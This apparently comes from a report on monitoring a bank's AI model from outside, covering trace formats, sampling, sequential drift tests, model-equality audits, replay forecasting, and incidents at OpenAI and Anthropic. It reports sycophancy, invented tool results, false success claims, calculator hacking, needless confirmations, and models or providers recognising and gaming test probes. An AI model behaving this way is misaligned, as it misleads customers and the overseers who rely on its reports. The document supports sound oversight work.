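The conventions are also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 replaced the attribute "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A service that sorts sessions by the old name would find none after the switch, which could look like a collapse in traffic. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software to keep the old names by default until a user chooses the new ones, so two parts of one application may use different names at the same time. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository, and Wang (2026),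 in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. The bank can still use the conventions, but its service should store the format version with every trace and convert old names to new ones as traces arrive.

Scores also have a common format. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a record that contains the name of the criterion, a number, a label such as "pass", and an explanation. The service attaches this record to the response it scored. The record includes a label because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. With this format, the bank could change evaluation suppliers and still read its old scores.

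### Identifiers that stay the same

The service needs a pseudonym for each customer that never changes, so that it can follow her across sessions without knowing who she is. The bank can produce one with a keyed hash, a calculation that always turns the same customer number into the same code and that nobody can repeat without a secret key. The bank keeps the key and gives the service only the codes. After an alert, the bank can use the key to work out which customers to phone.

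With a stable code for each customer, the one who went from asking about her spending once a week to asking eight times a day would appear as a single code with a rising count. If the bank gave every session a new code, her questions would seem to come from different customers. A stable code for each device would show when three logins use the same phone. To compare how the assistant treats older and younger customers, the service also needs an age band, which the bank must add before it removes dates of birth.

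Each version of the model, instructions, documents and tools also needs a stable identifier. Companies often release a change gradually, so for a few days some customers get version 41 of the instructions and others get version 42. If each trace includes the version number, the service can compare the two versions over the same hours. Without it, the service can detect only that failures rose that week, and the cause could be the new instructions or a slower blocking tool.

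Stable pseudonyms carry a privacy risk. According to research on AI agents cited by Rao and colleagues, the times and details of activity can help outsiders identify a user even when the identifier itself reveals nothing. Someone who saw the customer leave her card in a taxi on Tuesday could look for a matching session, then use her code to find all her other conversations. The bank can round the times and limit who may search by code, though rounding makes it harder to match records from different systems.

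### A sampling plan for the bank

How many sessions the bank should score depends partly on price. Suppose the judge model reads 6,000 tokens per session (a 4,000-token trace plus 2,000 tokens of criteria and reference material) and writes a 300-token verdict. MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* lists Anthropic's prices for October 2026, and Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* gives the same figures. Both are third-party guides, but Anthropic's own price list supports their figures for two of the three models here. It lists $0.10 per million tokens for text that Sonnet 5.5 has already stored, which is 0.05 times the normal rate, so the normal rate is $2. The same calculation gives $4 for Opus 5.5.

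Anthropic also halves the price of both input and output for work in batches, which don't return answers immediately. An external service can usually wait, so the cost per session is:

½ × (6,000 × input price + 300 × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

| Judge model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One session | 8,700 sessions | 1,000,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0004 | $3 | $375 |
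| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.0075 | $65 | $7,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.015 | $131 | $15,000 |

These figures depend heavily on the length of the verdict. If the judge reasons at length and writes 2,000 tokens instead of 300, the cost of a session with Sonnet roughly doubles to 1.6 cents.

For $375 a month, the bank can have the smallest model screen every session and record its language, its subject and any obvious fault. It could also afford to have Sonnet score every session on a single criterion, but twenty criteria with a separate call for each would cost $150,000 a month. Human review is limited too, since 1,000 sessions take about 50 hours to read. The bank therefore has good reason to limit detailed scoring to a sample.

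A purely random sample gives an honest overall rate but contains few sessions of any rare kind. The bank can add extra sessions of the kinds it worries about and then correct for having added them. Here it takes 5,000 sessions at random from the whole month, then tops up two groups:

| Kind of session | In the month | From the random sample | Extra | Total scored | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
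| A tool call failed | 10,000 | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Other sessions in Polish | 50,000 | 250 | 1,750 | 2,000 | 25 |
| All others | 940,000 | 4,700 | 0 | 4,700 | 200 |

The weight is the number of sessions in the month divided by the number scored, so it shows how many real sessions each scored one represents. Suppose the judge finds false claims of success in 200 of the sessions with a failed tool call, 20 of the Polish ones and 5 of the others. The estimate for the whole month is:

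200 × 5 + 20 × 25 + 5 × 200 = 2,500 sessions, or 0.25%

Without the weights, the bank would divide 225 failures by 8,700 sessions and get 2.6%, about ten times too high. The weighted figure is still rough, because five failures in the largest group account for 1,000 of the estimated 2,500, and one more would add 200.

The weights are valid only if the service picks the extra sessions at random within each group. Sessions that an employee chose because they looked odd can go to human review, but the calculation must exclude them. The bank must also account for any earlier sampling. If the application exports only a tenth of its traces, every weight has to be ten times larger.

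Sampling inside the application is also a poor way to collect suspicious sessions. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that are useful for sampling decisions at the start of a model call: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of them can be used to predict whether a tool will fail later, so the service has to select its extra sessions after they end.

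Even a good sample will rarely catch evidence split between sessions. If each session has a 1 in 200 chance of selection, the chance of sampling both halves of a two-session attack is 1 in 40,000. The bank can improve the odds by sampling 1 customer in 200 and scoring all of that customer's sessions. Two sessions under the same code then have a 1 in 200 chance of both being scored. If an attacker uses two accounts, the chance is still 1 in 40,000, so a search for split evidence has to start from the records of all the month's sessions.

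### Comparing a whole collection

OpenAI wrote a guide to this kind of comparison, which it calls "macro evals", with the consulting firm Slalom. Its worked example simulates a company that sells electric cars. One agent receives each order and hands parts of it to specialist agents for pricing, supply, compliance and similar matters. Promptfoo, a testing tool, has already graded each run on five criteria, including whether the evidence supports the final decision.

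The software first condenses each run into a short document that records the type of order, the agents involved, any problems and the outcome. It converts these documents into embeddings and groups the embeddings that lie close together. Details left out of a document can't affect the grouping, and OpenAI advises spending more effort on the documents than on the settings of the grouping method. The groups correspond to recognisable business problems, such as orders that agents keep rerouting. The software ranks them by how common and how severe they are, so a rare group can rank low.

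The next step is to find where a pattern is concentrated. OpenAI uses a ratio called lift:

lift = the pattern's share of one slice ÷ its share of all grouped runs

A slice could be a type of order or a version of the software. If false claims of success make up 4% of all the bank's grouped sessions but 12% of those under version 42, the lift is 3, and version 42 is the obvious place to start.

For a chosen pattern, the software then works backwards from the point where the problem surfaced and scores earlier events as possible sources:

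0.4 × proximity + 0.3 × frequency + 0.2 × bridge + 0.1 × role

An event scores highly if it happened close to the problem, recurs in other runs with the same pattern, connects different parts of the run, and involves an agent or tool whose job relates to the fault. OpenAI stresses that a high score only suggests what to inspect first and doesn't prove a cause. It recommends turning the clearest failures into regression tests, having people review a sample of the automatic grades, and tracking the patterns by model and instruction version.

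The guide demonstrates a procedure on invented data, and OpenAI doesn't measure how many real faults the procedure would find. It also has an important gap for the bank, because the software groups only runs that already show a sign of trouble, such as a failed grade or a request for review. This suits a recurring visible fault like the false claim about the card. But if older customers get cautious loan advice more often than younger ones, each of those answers may pass, and the software would then leave them all out. To look for failures that show only across many sessions, the bank would have to include the sessions that passed.

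### What "outside" means technically

A service is technically outside the application if no single fault can disable both. That takes five kinds of separation.

The service needs its own credentials, so that an expired password or a stolen key on the assistant's side doesn't also lock out the evaluators. It needs its own hosting, or one data centre failure will stop both the assistant and its check. It needs its own release schedule, because a faulty library added to both on the same day can break both. The judge should be a different model from the one in the assistant, on a fixed version where the provider offers one. Otherwise an update could lower the quality of the assistant's answers and change the standard for judging them at the same time. The service also needs its own record store, which the assistant's software can't alter or delete.

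The service also needs an alarm for when an application stops sending traces. Without traces, the service records no failed sessions, so a chart of failures would look the same as if every session had succeeded.

Even then, the judge often comes from the same model family as the assistant and may misread the same sentence in the same way. Hosting platforms resell models from several companies, so buying the judge from another supplier doesn't guarantee a different model. OpenTelemetry warns that, for this reason, the provider named in a trace may differ from the actual one. The judge and the assistant may also rely on the same fee schedule. If the schedule is wrong, the assistant will quote the wrong fee and the judge will approve it.

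The application's own logs are the hardest dependency for the service to remove. Suppose the card-blocking tool times out, but the code around it reports "success" to both the model and the log. The assistant then tells the customer that her card is blocked. The trace and a gateway copy both contain the false result, so even a perfect judge would pass the session. The service would need the card system's own records to discover that her card still works.

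## Repeated test prompts and the detection of change over time

Probes don't depend on the application's logs. They also hold the questions constant, so a change in what customers ask about can't distort the comparison. If the answers shift, the application has probably changed, whether or not anyone announced it.

Suppose the bank's service has 200 questions with known answers and sends ten of them, picked at random, every hour. For months the assistant gets about 2% wrong, and then the share rises to 5%. The service can usually narrow down the cause with some further probes:

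| Cause | Typical pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Answers change on many unrelated subjects | Send the probes to the model directly, without the bank's instructions |
| Edited instructions | The assistant changes but the model alone doesn't | Run the probes again with the previous instructions |
| Serving fault (a problem on the servers that run the model) | The same probe fails on some attempts and passes on others | Repeat one probe many times, at different hours |
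| Changed documents | Only questions on one subject are affected | Compare the passages that the search step returned before and after |

These patterns can overlap, for example when the bank edits its instructions in the same week as the provider updates the model.

### An early comparison and the argument about it

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same questions. In one test, the models had to judge whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with instructions to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while that of the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

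People disagreed about whether GPT-4 had become less capable or had only started to answer differently. The paper's figures support the second explanation. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite, so it scored about 50%. It would have scored close to zero on a set of primes and close to 100% on a set of composites. Its average answer also shrank from 638 characters to four, because it no longer wrote out the steps. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the drop came from the June version no longer following that instruction.

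An application that relied on the instruction would still have broken in June. But accuracy alone described the change poorly. A service that also recorded answer length and how often the model gave each answer would have made clear what had happened much sooner.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the comparison used two explicitly different versions, so it didn't uncover a secret change either. Finding unannounced changes requires testing the same product repeatedly. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, recording its responses to questions from 21 benchmarks every day or every month. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day, but Chauvin and colleagues report that it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

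### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, which is tolerable for a single test. If the service runs a fresh test every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

With hourly tests, a false alarm within the month is practically certain. The bank could make each daily test stricter by using a threshold of 5% ÷ 30, or about 0.17%, but it would then have to fix the number of tests in advance, and each test would miss most small changes. Testing the accumulated results every day doesn't solve the problem, because each test is another chance of a false alarm.

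### A test that is valid at every moment

A different kind of test lets the service look after every single probe. The service keeps a running score, W, which starts at 1. After each probe it multiplies W by

1 + L(x − p₀)

and it raises an alarm when W reaches 1/α. The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the result of the latest probe, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
- p₀ is the failure rate that the bank accepts as normal, here 2%.
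- L is a positive number, fixed in advance, that sets how strongly W reacts to each result. It must be less than 1/p₀, so that W always stays above zero.
- α is the highest chance of a false alarm that the bank will accept. At 5%, the alarm threshold is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

W can be thought of as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that probes will fail. If the true failure rate is p₀, the average multiplier is 1 + L(p₀ − p₀) = 1, so the game is fair. If more than 5% of such gamblers reached $20 and stopped there, their money alone would come to more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 for every gambler who started. Since nobody can hold less than zero, the average would then exceed $1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance that W ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the testing continues. If the true rate is below p₀, the game is worse than fair and the chance is smaller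 still. This result is called Ville's inequality, after a 1939 work.

The best L depends on the change that the bank wants to catch. For a rise from 2% to 5%, W grows fastest with L = (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.02 × 0.98) = 1.53. Each failure then multiplies W by 2.50 and each pass by 0.9694. Four failures in the first 25 probes are enough for an alarm. When the true rate is 5%, the average number of probes needed is about:

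ln 20 ÷ (0.05 × ln 2.50 + 0.95 × ln 0.9694) ≈ 184

At ten probes an hour, that takes about 18 hours. The real average is about 20 probes higher, because the last failure usually raises W above 20, not exactly to 20.

The guarantee depends on p₀. If the assistant's normal failure rate is really 3%, W will reach 20 about half the time even though nothing has changed. The bank therefore needs a good baseline before it starts. If a judge model scores the answers, the baseline has to include the judge's mistakes.

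W also shrinks while results are normal. After 500 normal probes it is typically about 0.002, and detecting a rise to 5% would then take around 560 more probes instead of 184. The bank can restart W at 1 every month or after every release, but each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. Keeping a separate score for each subject adds to the risk in the same way. With 20 subjects, the bank can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by raising each threshold from 20 to 400, which doubles the average wait to about 368 probes per subject.

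*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to scores with any value from 0 to 1, such as a reply's toxicity. The test sends each prompt to both the old model and the current one, and a small neural network learns from earlier scores how to bet on the difference. The user can also set a tolerance, so that W grows only if the behaviour has changed by more than that amount.

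They tested this on three small open models whose safety training they had undone by further training. With up to 2,000 samples per test, they detected even the slightest of these changes almost 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%. In a test of translation quality, they needed only about 100 samples to distinguish two models in nearly every run. The method requires access to the old version or a stock of its answers, so the bank would have to collect answers before the provider withdraws that version. The method also detects changes only in the qualities it scores, so it would miss a change in the assistant's tone if it scored only toxicity.

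### Comparing whole answers

Another approach is to compare the answers themselves, without deciding in advance which quality matters. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one group of answers from a trusted copy of a model, or from the same service at an earlier date, and another from the service under test. They define the similarity of two answers to the same prompt as the number of positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the groups A and B is then:

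average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If groups A and B come from the same model, an answer in A should resemble those in B about as much as it resembles the others in A, and the distance between the groups should be near zero. To judge whether a distance is too large to be chance, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the groups many times, recalculate the distance each time, and compare the results with the original.

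Gao and colleagues sent 25 prompts about ten times each and compared the first 50 tokens of the answers. They looked for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, and for quantisation, in which a provider stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The median power was 77.4%, so they would detect a typical change of this kind about three times in four. They could also detect further training on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Further training on one subject evidently affects a model's answers on others, so the test prompts need not cover the subject of the training.

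"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests run in summer 2024 on 31 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a model) for four of Meta's open Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

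A detected difference isn't necessarily a decline. In a coding test, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. A provider may also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried Model Equality Testing on this case. When the cheaper model was a quantised version of a small model, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% false alarm rate. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software, so an honest provider could fail the test.

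A trusted local copy of the model makes other tests possible. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that draws a single answer from the service and about 100 from the copy, then checks whether the service's tokens rank where they should among the copy's probabilities. Because the test requires a copy of the model, it can't be used on closed models.

When an application uses tools, its choice of tool may be more informative than the wording of its replies. *AgentProv* (2026) sends an agent a set of standard requests and compares how often it chooses each tool. At the bank, this could show that the assistant had started opening disputes immediately instead of asking a question first.

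### Tracking a model through single tokens

Long answers are expensive to collect every hour, so recent methods use as little as one token of output. Some providers return log probabilities along with the text, which show how likely the model was to write each of the top candidates for the next token. In a 2025 method, Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities between two periods. The log probabilities vary slightly from request to request, but a change to the model shifts their averages.

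Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, worked with text alone because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. They look for prompts for which the two most likely output tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature zero, the rounding differences described earlier make a model answer such a prompt sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that one of the tokens no longer appears in the answers. To find these prompts, they send very short inputs three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

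In both papers, the researchers made many slightly altered copies of open models and measured how well each method distinguished them from the originals. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Costs assume hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | Set of altered models | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 2025 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
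| 100 algebra questions | 2025 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 2025 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Near-tied prompts | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |

The two sets contain different models, so only scores from the same year are comparable. The researchers also designed both the test set and the winning methods. Many of the changes were far smaller than those Gao and colleagues had in mind, some as small as a single step of further training.

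Results on live services are harder to verify. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. They also used near-tied prompts to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

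For the bank, these methods would be a cheap first check. They can show that the underlying model has changed but not whether the change matters to customers, so the service would run its full set of questions whenever they detect a change. They also need direct access to the model, because the bank's chat window offers neither log probabilities nor a temperature setting. A service that tests only the model will miss any change to the bank's instructions or documents.

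### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

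Before the release, a few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the results on OpenAI's standard test sets looked good. The small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reactions more weight than the testers' concerns.

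Those reactions were a poor guide to this fault because people often enjoy agreement. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward when training the update, and it believes this weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. An outside service that compared whole answers would probably have detected a change by Saturday. That alone wouldn't have shown that anything was wrong, because OpenAI had already released several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. To recognise the fault, the service would have needed probes that invited sycophancy, such as a message from someone who plans to put all his savings into a friend's untested business. It could then set x to 1 whenever the model endorsed the plan and run the sequential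 test on the results.

Such probes would have revealed the problem a day or two earlier at most, since OpenAI noticed it by Sunday. They would have been more valuable as evidence that didn't depend on whether users were pleased. They would also have missed part of the problem. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, and a new test account has no such memory.

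### Anthropic's three serving faults

In August and September 2025, three separate faults degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude models, although Anthropic had not set out to change the models themselves. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the details:

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September | Worse answers for 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
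| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer, or obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed a fault in a compiler, which translates programs for the hardware | From late August; withdrawn on 4 and 12 September | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how it distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but staff didn't immediately connect them to the change. Anthropic reported on 12 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

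Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, and it released changes to small groups first. It says these checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems, and the faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports look contradictory. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

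Outside probes would have been good at catching the stray Thai characters, which are easy to find automatically and almost never appear in a normal answer about bank fees. One or two would have been strong evidence of a fault. The misrouted requests were much harder to detect. Suppose a probe fails half the time on a wrong server and 2% of the time elsewhere. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only from 2% to about 2.4%. Even with L chosen for exactly this case, the sequential test would need about 8,400 probes on average, or 35 days at ten an hour. With 16% misrouted, the rate rises to 9.7% and the test needs an average of 38 probes, or about four hours. The bank's service would therefore probably have missed the fault for most of August, but it could have caught it quickly if misrouting had stayed near its peak.

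The methods that read single tokens share this weakness. If 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server, a check with 15 short requests, the number used for near-tied prompts, has an 89% chance of never reaching one.

Test results also depend on the platform through which a probe reaches the model. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults didn't affect outside platforms. A service that probed Claude through Bedrock would have learned little about what customers experienced on Anthropic's own interface. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server as the first, so one user could get many bad answers while another got none. Probes should therefore start many new sessions instead of continuing one.

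Even an early alarm wouldn't have identified the compiler fault. The fault depended on details such as how many requests a server was processing together, and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. An outsider could have shown Anthropic that the failure rate had risen, and at what hours, but finding the cause required access to the servers.

### What fixed probes miss

A fixed set of questions can detect only changes that affect the answers to those questions. If all 200 of the bank's probes are single questions in English, they won't reveal that the assistant has become worse at handling disputes in Polish or at using information from the start of a long conversation. Comparing whole answers helps when a change affects the model broadly, but Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor activated by a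 rare phrase.

The service can add questions as staff discover new failures, and replace outdated questions. Each new question needs its own baseline, so the old and new sets should run side by side for a few weeks. Otherwise, lower scores caused by harder questions would look like a decline in the assistant's performance.

A probe that arrives every hour in the same words is also easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues write that a provider could identify monitoring requests and keep its answers to them consistent while changing the model for everyone else. They argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere that an auditor might notice, and that discovery would damage the provider's reputation more than undisclosed updates do. The practice is therefore probably rare, but still possible. The bank's staff could also give a probe special treatment without intending to deceive anyone.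 If they see it fail, they might add a line to the instructions that fixes that one question, and the score would improve with no benefit to a customer who phrases it differently.

Ordinary engineering can have the same effect. Gao and colleagues mention a provider that disclosed using semantic caching, which stores an answer and returns it when a similar question arrives. An hourly probe might then get an answer stored before the model changed. Providers can also make a method unusable unintentionally. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. This blocked their one-token requests on that route, although OpenAI's own interface still accepted them.

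The service can make its probes harder to single out by rewording them, sending them at irregular times and from several accounts, and keeping some secret from the bank's staff. Models can also detect that they are being tested, and rewording may not prevent that. The best safeguard is to compare the assistant's answers to probes with its answers to real customers. If it quotes the right withdrawal fee to test accounts 98% of the time but to real customers only 90%, the bank should not rely on the probes until it can explain the gap.

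## Replaying real conversations through a model

In replay, a model writes a new reply to part of a recorded conversation. Unlike probes, replay uses messages from real customers, so nobody has to invent the questions and they rarely look like tests. Before the bank adopts a new model, it can use replay to estimate how often the model will fail.

Suppose the bank wants to move its assistant to a newer model. The service would go through six steps:

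1. Take a random sample of 100,000 customer messages from the past few weeks, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Replace names, account numbers and other identifying details with invented ones.
3. Delete the old assistant's reply to the sampled message and everything after it.
4. Give the rest to the new model, together with the bank's instructions and the passages that the search step found at the time, and record its reply.
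5. Have a judge model score the reply for each known kind of failure, and have another model look for kinds that nobody has listed.
6. Divide the number of failures of each kind by the number of replies.

If the judge finds 90 false claims of success, the estimated rate is 90 per 100,000 replies. Because the sample is random, this rate also predicts how often customers will see such claims, as long as they keep making similar requests. A score on deliberately difficult questions can show that one model is better than another, but not how often customers will see a failure.

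### Why real conversations cover more

Many requests belong to the long tail, the kinds that are each rare but together make up a notable share. Suppose the bank's customers send 1,000 unusual kinds of message, each 1 in 10,000 of the total, so that together they make up a tenth of all messages. Staff who write tests would have to think of every kind, but a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten of each and probably miss none. The sample would also include the typing errors, changes of subject and half-explained problems that people seldom write into tests.

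Ten examples of an unusual kind of message may not be enough to reveal a failure. If the new model fails on half of them, the service has five bad replies among 100,000 and will overlook them unless the judge recognises the fault. Replay makes rare situations much easier to collect, but failures in them are as hard to recognise as before.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has tested replay on its own products under the name Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These covered four reasoning models: GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers used conversations with each model to forecast the failure rates of the next. They left out Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and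 users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

The study tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, and nine were misaligned behaviours, in which the model acts against what people intend, such as by inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge and scored only the new reply.

Replay predicted the direction of changes in disallowed content more often than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real conversations that OpenAI selected because earlier models had answered them badly. The set covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three forecast releases, the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six errors from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model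 failed any of the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change each time, while the real rate changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18 from a very low base. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the extremism results show how a test set can stop predicting changes once every model passes it.

Predicting the size of a rate is harder. Williams and colleagues measure the error as the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. That was the median error, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies, show the range:

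| Failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay clearly showed in advance that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often as its predecessor. But its estimate was off by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

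The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best test because the researchers made them without seeing the outcome. They registered a first version before the release in March 2026 and revised it in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the real results. They compared these forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. Replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but was no more accurate overall. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine.

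The bank can take only limited reassurance from this result, because it can't know in advance which rates will change. But if it assumed that no rates would change, it would never get a warning. In six of nine categories, replay also beat rate estimates derived from the challenging prompts. The researchers don't count this as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

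Calculator hacking, which arrived with GPT-5.1, was also the only new misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knows to have appeared in ChatGPT over this period. The researchers later ran their automated search for new faults on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found that it would have revealed the behaviour before release. This shows that replay can expose a fault that the previous model didn't have. But calculator hacking was an easy case, because no other misaligned behaviour they tracked was as common in any of the models.

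### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, or because customers have started to have different conversations. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed real GPT-5.4 conversations through GPT-5.4 itself. Since the model and the conversations matched real use, any large gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main source of the worst errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected.

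The bank can run the same check before it trusts a forecast. Suppose the current model makes 50 false claims of success per 100,000 replies in real use but only 40 in replay, and the new model makes 90 in replay. If the simulation distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the bank should expect the new model to make about 113 per 100,000 replies in real use (50 × 90 ÷ 40).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing a simulation of the new model with one of its predecessor. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on real GPT-5.5 conversations, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI had changed its method so much since the previous release that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what had happened. This is a loss, because checking forecasts after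 release is one of the main attractions of the method. The evidence so far also comes from OpenAI's tests of its own method, mostly on data that outsiders can't examine.

The age of the conversations also matters. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would probably have worked better.

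### Simulated tools

The new model can't use the bank's real tools during a replay, because its requests would actually block a customer's card or open a second dispute. The service could instead return the tool results stored in the trace, but this works only while the new model makes the same calls as the old one.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, its coding agent. They gave the imitating model four kinds of help:

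- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The original session is especially useful for reproducing failures like the lost card because it records when the tool timed out, so the imitated tool can time out at the same point. The researchers note that unexpected tool errors often lead models to misbehave.

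To measure realism, they showed a discriminator, a judge based on GPT-5.4, the start of a session and two endings in random order. The judge had to pick which ending was real and which was simulated. Without the four kinds of help, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of trials. With all four, it did so in 49.5%. A judge that can't tell the endings apart would be wrong half the time, so 49.5% means this judge did little better than guessing, not that half the simulated sessions were realistic.

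A better judge might still notice differences. OpenAI reports 42% for GPT-5.6, which also served as the judge. More reassuringly, when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions with simulated tools, most kinds of misaligned behaviour occurred about as often as in reality.

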